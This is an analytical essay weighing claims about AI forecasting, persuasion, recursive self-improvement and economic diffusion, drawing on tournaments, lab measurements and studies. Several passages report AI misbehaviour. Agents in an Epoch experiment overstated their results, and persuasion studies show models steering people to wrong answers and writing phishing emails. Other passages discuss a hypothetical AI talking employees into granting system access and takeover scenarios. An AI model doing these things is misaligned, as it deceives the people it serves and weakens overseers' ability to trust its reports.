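If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 percent gets an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Nobody can do better on average without learning something that changes the odds. A forecaster who says 60 percent averages 0.22, which is only slightly worse. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is irreducible error, so a more skilled forecaster can reduce only the second.

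Nobody can observe *p*, the true chance of an event. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A perfect forecaster would get about the same score on events that each had a true chance of 9 percent, since 0.09 × 0.91 is 0.082. But a fallible forecaster could also get 0.081 on events that somebody better informed would have called with near certainty, so nobody can tell from the score alone how much forecasts could still improve.

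The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It also denies that there is a single human level, since the best forecaster in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Methods also improve, so someone who placed the limit at the human level in 1980 would have based it on professional pundits. In 2010 they would have based it on individual superforecasters, and in 2020 on teams of superforecasters working without software. The project makes the same argument about persuasion, since nobody who had seen only their native village could have predicted that anyone would be as persuasive as Ronald Reagan.

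This history shows that people are bad at recognising a ceiling on performance, which is a fair point against Narayanan and Kapoor, but it does not show that the present ceiling is far away. The AI Futures Project itself concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that forecasting may have little room for improvement.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses the strongest numerical evidence that forecasting is close to its limit, a study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues. The study found that the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent for sports and 6 percent for films. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that forecasters can still improve substantially.

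Those percentages refer to root mean squared error, which for yes-or-no questions is the square root of the average Brier score. This measure makes skill look small. Suppose home teams win 60 percent of games and a simple model gives them a 60 percent chance every time. Its average Brier score is 0.24. Now suppose the home team's true chance is 75 percent in half the games and 45 percent in the other half, and a perfect forecaster knows which games are which. That forecaster's root mean squared error is only about 5 percent lower than the simple model's. A 3 percent gain could therefore be more than half of the possible improvement, or a small part of it, depending on how much the true odds vary.

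### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run the closest thing to a direct test of AI against human forecasters. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by March 15. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. It then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast and compared the two.

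*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score for every season in which it was compared with the Pro team. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
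| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The scale is logarithmic, so a score of −20 means that the bots gave roughly 18 percent less probability than the Pros to what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction looked very safe when they published it in the second quarter of 2025, but a year later the gap between the bots and the Pros had almost disappeared.

The small gap does not establish a tie, because either side could have been modestly better without the tournament detecting it. The 95 percent confidence interval in spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, and the summer result implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The Pros also did better on 64 percent of the spring questions, and the result was close only because many of the bots' wins were larger.

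Individual Pros have kept more of a lead. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best. Although the win is more famous than the Pro comparison, it is therefore weaker evidence of how AI performs against trained teams.

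Some forecasters have changed their minds about how well AI can forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now considers them close. De Neufville has been working with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, but the Metaculus scores also support this view.

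### The argument over ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. The institute generates "dataset" questions automatically from series such as share prices and conflict records. The "market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often call for judgement about one-off events.

In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), and the Forecasting Research Institute projected parity for late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, where they had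 led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. The AI systems keep improving and answer new questions, while the comparison uses a statistical adjustment in place of new human forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound, and the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

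Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters see the market's current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether anyone improved on it. As of August 11, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had done worse than the price they were given. None had reliably beaten it, after allowing for the chance that some of the 527 entrants would look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their parity on these questions may therefore partly mean that they are about equally good at not worsening a price that other people worked out. Parity would also be expected if the market were already near the limit of possible accuracy, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

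Earlier claims that AI matched human forecasters often relied on questions that had already been resolved, so an AI might find the answer in its training data or in a misdated news article. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one such test in which a system scored 0.108 and the superforecaster median was 0.111, but some search results included later information. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because nobody knows the answers when the bots submit their forecasts.

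### How the forecasting prediction stands

As of December 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting holds as they wrote it, since no tournament has shown AI meaningfully beating a team of trained forecasters. If people are already near the limit of what anyone can know, the bots should now level off near human performance; otherwise, they should soon pull ahead. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer is much too small to tell which is happening.

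A bot team would clearly refute this claim if it led the Pros on geopolitical questions over several seasons, with the confidence interval for its lead entirely above zero. Detecting a small lead would take more questions than Metaculus has used. The spring margin of error was about 3.6 points on 99 questions, and halving it would take roughly 400 questions. A lead as large as the one the Pros held in 2025 would show up immediately.

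The result also depends on which tools the human team can use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue elsewhere in the essay that AI should be compared with people who use AI. By that standard AI could hardly ever win, because the people could copy its answer. But their forecasting prediction allows the human team only "simple automated tools", which makes the prediction testable.

Even if AI forecasts never become more accurate, they are cheaper and faster than human ones. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. An AI that forecasts only as well as a good team of analysts could therefore provide forecasts of that quality before every decision.

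Planning also requires a different kind of forecast from the ones in these tournaments, because a schemer needs to know what will happen *if* it takes some step. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute think AI has improved since then but is still behind top superforecasters. They are also using a clone of the strategy game *Civilization* to study forecasts of cause and effect, because an experimenter can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Long-range forecasts are even harder to test because the results take decades to arrive.

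According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

### Changing minds and changing behaviour

Irreducible error applies less well to persuasion than to forecasting. Even a forecaster who knows the true odds will make some errors because of chance. The listener's resistance is mostly what limits a persuader, and there is no formula for the least resistance a listener could have. A persuader with more patience or better information about the listener might do better, so the case for a human-level limit has to come from experiments.

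Most persuasion experiments measure stated opinions. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people held short online debates against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received basic personal details about the person they were debating, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4 percent of the comparisons that were not ties. Without them, its advantage over people was not statistically significant. The human debaters were ordinary participants, so the experiment did not test AI against trained persuaders.

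*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a much larger study, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions increased persuasiveness by up to 27 percent. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual mattered less. These results don't fully support either side. AI persuasion evidently had room to improve, but the gains came mainly from deliberate training, whereas in the usual takeover story they come with greater general intelligence. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

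Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the persuasion tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* because participants had little or nothing to lose by agreeing with the chatbot. Some tests merely asked people whether they believed a claim. Others asked for a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without any pressure. The researchers who ran the study warned that it was not a social science experiment.

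*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) comes closer to testing the prediction. People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers while a human or a Claude model tried to steer them, sometimes towards wrong answers. The human persuaders also had money at stake. Claude succeeded more often than they did, even when following its advice cost the quiz takers money. This counts somewhat against the prediction, but the human persuaders were not professionals, the sums were small, and the quiz takers who lost money did not know they were acting against their interests.

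It is unclear from the prediction's wording whether that last kind of case counts. If deceiving people counts, fraud is the natural test. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people who had agreed to take part in a study. AI-written messages got 54 percent of recipients to click on a link, the same rate as messages written by human experts, compared with 12 percent for generic messages. The study measured a real action and compared AI with trained people, but clicking on a link is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

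Existing evidence casts doubt on the prediction about persuasion when the stakes are low, but the prediction is largely untested when they are high. Refuting it would require an AI to outdo experienced salespeople, fundraisers or con artists at getting people to accept a serious loss. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve the most informative experiments of this kind, so the evidence may have to come from records of actual fraud.

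The prediction could also be correct and still offer little reassurance. Suppose one employee in a thousand would give a stranger access to a company's systems after a clever enough conversation. A human con artist might try a few dozen employees before somebody noticed. An equally skilled AI could talk to 5,000 at once, and on average five would agree.

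## Would AI that automates AI research remove the limits?

Takeover scenarios rely less on today's AI than on what AI could become once it does AI research. The AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to produce models so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do stop mattering, and it thinks little would delay the process. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI, and can put a new model to work as soon as they finish training it, whereas a hospital may take years to trust a new system.

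In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their argument does not assume that self-improvement is impossible. An AI that rewrote its training code over a weekend would still have to wait months to learn whether a new drug worked, and a regulator would still decide whether anyone could sell it.

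Narayanan and Kapoor write that these limits "are (and should be) external to those systems", which is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. People can remove some of the limits, such as rules and approvals, but not others, such as the time a disease takes to progress. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to help politicians and officials remove the rules and approvals. AI companies also face few outside limits when they use their own models for research. So it matters a great deal how much that research speeds up, and people began to measure this in 2026.

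### How the loop works

An AI company improves its models largely by trial and error. Researchers think of a change, write the code, test it on a small scale, and add it to the next big training run if it helps. If AI does some of this work, the company can try more ideas each month. The next model then arrives sooner or is better, and it can do a larger share of the work on its successor.

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports an estimate by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, that fewer than a hundred top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. If AI matched them, a company could run thousands or millions of copies. Research based on interviews with AI researchers suggests that progress could become 2 to 20 times faster, and Davidson's own estimates include a thousandfold leap in capabilities in one year.

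Automating all the research would not be enough to cause such an explosion. Each improvement makes AI a faster researcher, but the next improvement may be harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Suppose AI does all the research, the first round of improvement takes 12 months, and each round doubles the speed of research. If each round requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third takes 6.75. Every round takes three-quarters as long as the last, so even an endless series would finish within 12 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 48 months. In reality, something such as a shortage of chips would stop the series, but progress could be extremely fast before then.

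If each round instead requires three times as much research as the one before, the rounds take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam, a technology writer who correctly predicted the boom in solar power and batteries, concludes from the available data that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he warns that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, doubts that whether this happens matters much in practice, because he expects AI to be superhuman in most respects soon even without an intelligence explosion.

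### Are good ideas getting harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that improvements to AI will probably become harder to find, as they have in other fields. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion needs strong evidence that AI will be an exception.

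The history of chips also partly supports the other side. The doublings continued for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers, which made up for the growing difficulty. Hiring is slow, since it takes more than twenty years to raise and train an engineer, but a company can copy an AI researcher as fast as it can obtain chips. For diminishing returns to prevent an explosion, research would have to get harder faster than the supply of AI researchers grew. Thorstad's examples make that plausible, but the researchers in them were all human.

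Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about herding. In their original essay, they note that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, yet one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of the past decade. Before that, researchers neglected neural networks for decades because they were unfashionable. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Johan Chu and James Evans's study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers.

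AI systems that do research could make herding worse, because a million copies of one model would be trained on the same literature and would probably favor the same ideas. However, a company could assign some copies to work for a year on an unpopular idea, which could hurt a human researcher's career. The AI Futures Project agrees that conformity might slow AI research, but regards it as a risk in every field and sees no sign in the current pace of AI progress that this is happening.

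### What one slow step does to the total

Research also has steps that AI may not speed up, and these can limit how much faster research gets overall. Suppose AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20 percent unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 28, with 8 days for the first part and 20 for the second, so research would be about 3.6 times faster. Even if the first part took no time, research would be only 5 times faster.

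In general, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k*, the total speed-up is

1 ÷ [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*].

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As the other work speeds up, the slow part's share of the researchers' time grows, in the example from 20 percent to 71 percent (20 days out of 28). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a possible constraint on OpenAI's research, along with a shortage of computing power for experiments.

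The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before, but people change how they work when one task becomes much easier. If writing code takes almost no effort, a team can build rough versions of ten ideas instead of debating which one to build. This can raise the total gain above what the formula predicts, but it also makes the amount of code a poor measure of progress.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observes that a strict bottleneck in other work would limit how much more code engineers could produce by coding faster. For example, if coding used to take half of everyone's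 time and every project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double the output. An eightfold rise would then mean engineers are writing a lot of code they would not have bothered to write before.

### Learning to drive

Some knowledge comes only from slow or risky real-world experience. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours because it could play millions of games against itself at no risk to anyone. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. But the process took more than two decades, because a mistake could kill someone and engineers had to expand testing gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face the same obstacle in areas such as medicine and economic policy, where learning something new may require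 experiments on people.

The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It concludes that self-driving cars took decades because their software learned inefficiently from data. AI may well become more efficient, and the project sees no reason why it should stop at the human level. It makes the same argument about social knowledge, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day and a more efficient learner might learn a great deal from them.

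The comparison with teenagers is a bit unfair, because they have already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. A more serious problem is that learning to drive is different from proving that a driver is safe. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. A self-driving car that was exactly as safe would have about a 5 percent chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, so a company would need about that many miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its car was safer. A faster learner would still need those miles, though simulations and records of minor crashes can replace some of them.

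The example therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in fields where society insists on proof before it allows AI to act. It is less relevant to AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time and an engineer may know the result by the next morning. Self-improvement could make AI much better at designing AI long before it knew much more about medicine or economic policy.

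Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's role in its own development to grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees but doesn't find this reassuring, because continuous growth can still be very fast. In the earlier example, the loop that finished within 48 months had no sudden jump.

### The doubts of 2025

Until recently, many specialists thought that the methods behind chatbots would stop yielding progress before automated AI research became an issue. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for years that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) cited a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in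 which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

They were right that one kind of scaling had stalled. OpenAI later published figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved in those years mainly because the company trained them to reason through problems step by step. Prediction began to improve again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a huge jump by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

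The leading companies' models were still improving quickly in autumn 2026, so anyone who took the survey to mean that progress would soon stall was wrong. The survey's actual question remains open because nobody has built strong AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, a growing number of researchers regarded language models as a dead end even in 2026 and wanted new designs. But if AI can do research, it might help find those designs, so doubts about today's methods are less reassuring than they used to be.

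### Inside Anthropic

METR made the most direct measurement of the loop so far. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data for eleven weeks, including test scores for unreleased models, and let them hold about 15 interviews with key staff. METR published its findings on November 5, 2026, and Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes them at length (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

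METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. With a lot of uncertainty, it attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

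This result supports the AI Futures Project's view. A doubling is at the bottom of the range of 2 to 20 times that researchers gave in interviews, but people were still directing the work. The speed-up also surprised well-informed observers. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

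The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

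The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. Those using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, with good reason. In its 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI but believed that it had made them 20 percent faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes newer data in which AI tools do seem to save developers time.

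Even if the employees were right, Amdahl's law could explain why the company was only twice as fast. Doing 55 percent of the work twelve times as fast, and the rest at the same speed, doubles the overall speed. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, by the company's count (Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*). "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

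### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI's figures are more detailed and more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often its agents finish a task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also depended heavily on the type of work:

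| Task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

The rapid rise supports the AI Futures Project's position, but the unevenness is the condition under which Amdahl's law predicts a bottleneck. OpenAI warns that the trend may partly reflect changes in which tasks employees give to agents. If employees hand over harder work as the agents improve, the figures understate the progress.

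The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the working time of OpenAI's agents rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. It also reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That is only about 17 percent faster than the general trend since late 2024, which Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, puts at 14 points a year.

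That is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect than to an explosion. But 16.4 is an average, and agents did little for most of the period it covers. OpenAI disclosed in September that agents worked fewer total hours than people across its research organisation until June 2026. Research that agents did in the autumn may not affect a finished model for months. If the loop is strong, OpenAI's rate should rise well above 16.4 in 2027.

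OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 people without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far less than the figure from Anthropic's polls. Staff said the main ideas behind the company's latest models still came mostly from people. One claimed to be better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

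Another essay by Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to criticise popular forecasts. METR produces a well-known chart of the longest tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. If the trend continued, by 2027 AI would be doing tasks that take people years. But OpenAI's agents still fail more than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, and Naam finds that the gap between the forecasts and this record is growing. He attributes the gap to the benchmarks, which have to use tidy tasks that a computer can mark. METR has been trying to fix this problem, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

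### When agents work alone

A fully automatic loop would require AI to do whole research projects, including choosing what to try and recognising when it has failed. In two experiments in 2026, researchers gave agents whole projects, and the agents did badly in both.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of access to Anthropic's models, extra computing credits and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

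The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial plans resembled those of the human researchers. But they abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets. They spent less than half of their budget for Anthropic's models and stopped hours before their time ran out. They had other AI tools review their drafts. These tools never recommended acceptance and found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. This suggests that AI can already recognise weak research fairly well but cannot work out how to improve it.

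The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. Narayanan and Kapoor both worked on the study, and its result suits their view, although their co-authors include researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute. When the team repeated one of the projects with an OpenAI model, that model failed in much the same ways.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the other experiment, in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. The human method teaches a model from its own past mistakes. After experiments using thousands of dollars of computing time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results, so a company that relied on such agents would need people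 to check their claims, which would add another slow step.

These results clearly support Narayanan and Kapoor on whether AI could run the loop by itself in mid-2026. They do not contradict METR, which measured how much faster people work with AI and had data on newer models than either experiment used.

Acceleration seems to have arrived before autonomy. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), forecasters estimated the chance that progress would become three times as fast if AI beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. The median expert put it at only 20.5 percent, and the median superforecaster at 18 percent. A year later, agents were failing at six-day projects, yet Anthropic's pace had already roughly doubled.

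That makes Narayanan and Kapoor's position harder to defend, even if AI never does AI research without people. They accept that they would be wrong if someone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. If the whole industry kept up a doubled pace, it would make twenty years of progress, at the earlier pace, in ten. The external limits they rely on would have to hold against much more capable systems, and institutions would have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability.

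## How quickly does AI change the economy once it exists?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better model changes little until somebody builds a product with it, customers adopt it, and organisations rearrange their work around it. They expect this to take decades, however fast AI research becomes. The AI Futures Project replies that this account describes cautious institutions such as hospitals, and that bolder users will determine how fast AI changes the world.

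### From invention to diffusion

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which may require new laws, new habits and changes in how firms are organised. They argue that something limits the speed of each stage.

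Unreliability often holds back AI products. Suppose an agent that books business trips has to get 20 steps right and gets each one right 95 percent of the time. It will book only 36 percent of trips without a mistake (0.95²⁰). A product can improve with experience, but its mistakes in the meantime cost customers money. Much of what employees know about their organisation is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this process in each industry, or even each firm.

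Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further where mistakes can injure people or deprive them of their freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old, partly because people can check a simple formula more easily than a complex model.

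Their main example of what can go wrong is a tool from Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals. The tool predicted which patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so the prescriptions in old records reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. A useful warning has to come before the doctor notices anything, when there is no prescription to go by.

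Some of these worries have led to laws that slow AI adoption. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Governments can also add limits when a new danger appears. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor don't approve of every such delay, and they take seriously the concern that rules for high-risk AI could lead to "runaway bureaucracy".

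### Test scores and jobs

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can learn remarkably little from this about whether AI can practise law. The exam mostly tests legal knowledge, and language models are especially good at recalling and applying what they have memorised. A person who passes usually has many of the other abilities a lawyer needs, so passing is better evidence that a person can do the job than that a model can.

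A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. AI benchmarks tend to lack it because they favour tasks that are easy to mark. Sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers, so it makes a convenient benchmark. Preparing a court filing is much harder to test because it involves judgement, and good lawyers may disagree about the best strategy. Yet automating that work would change the profession far more than automating the sorting of requests.

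Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building the actual product and testing it with professionals in realistic conditions. When they wrote in 2025, such studies generally found modest benefits, with AI helping workers rather than replacing them. Copywriters and translators were exceptions and had already lost a substantial number of jobs.

This argument shows that an exam score is weak evidence that AI can do a lawyer's job, not that AI can't do it. Results from realistic tests also go out of date. In 2025, AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest to Narayanan and Kapoor. In mid-2026, Narayanan told Mounk that software engineering had adopted AI faster than any other field.

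### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as their model for what happens after a technology works. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but according to the economic historian Paul David, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years afterward.

In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. At first, many owners replaced only the engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of production. Workers in the new factories had more autonomy, so owners also had to change how they hired and trained people. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in many industries had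 to experiment.

The AI Futures Project thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it is so general and, in some ways, so similar to a person. A lawyer can consult a chatbot much as they would a paralegal, without redesigning the office. If future AI can take over a role designed for a human employee, firms could skip much of the reorganisation that electricity required. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people take time to change how they work, even when a product is free and available to everyone overnight. A law firm can give everyone a chatbot in an afternoon, but it still has to decide who checks the drafts and what to do with the junior staff who used to write them.

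### How much people use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by three economists, which found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. But AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours.

The range is wide because the survey recorded daily use in broad time ranges. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* combines answers about how many days people used AI with answers about how long they used it each day. Among workers who had used it in the previous month, 47 percent chose "between 15 and 59 minutes" a day, so the paper can give only a lower and an upper bound.

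If a hundred people each work 40 hours a week and use AI for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of that time, they use it for 20 to 140 hours in total. About 27 of the hundred had used AI for work in the previous week, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), so those 27 used it for between 45 minutes and five hours each, on average. Narayanan and Kapoor convert this into a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people got about 25 percent more done in the hours when they used AI.

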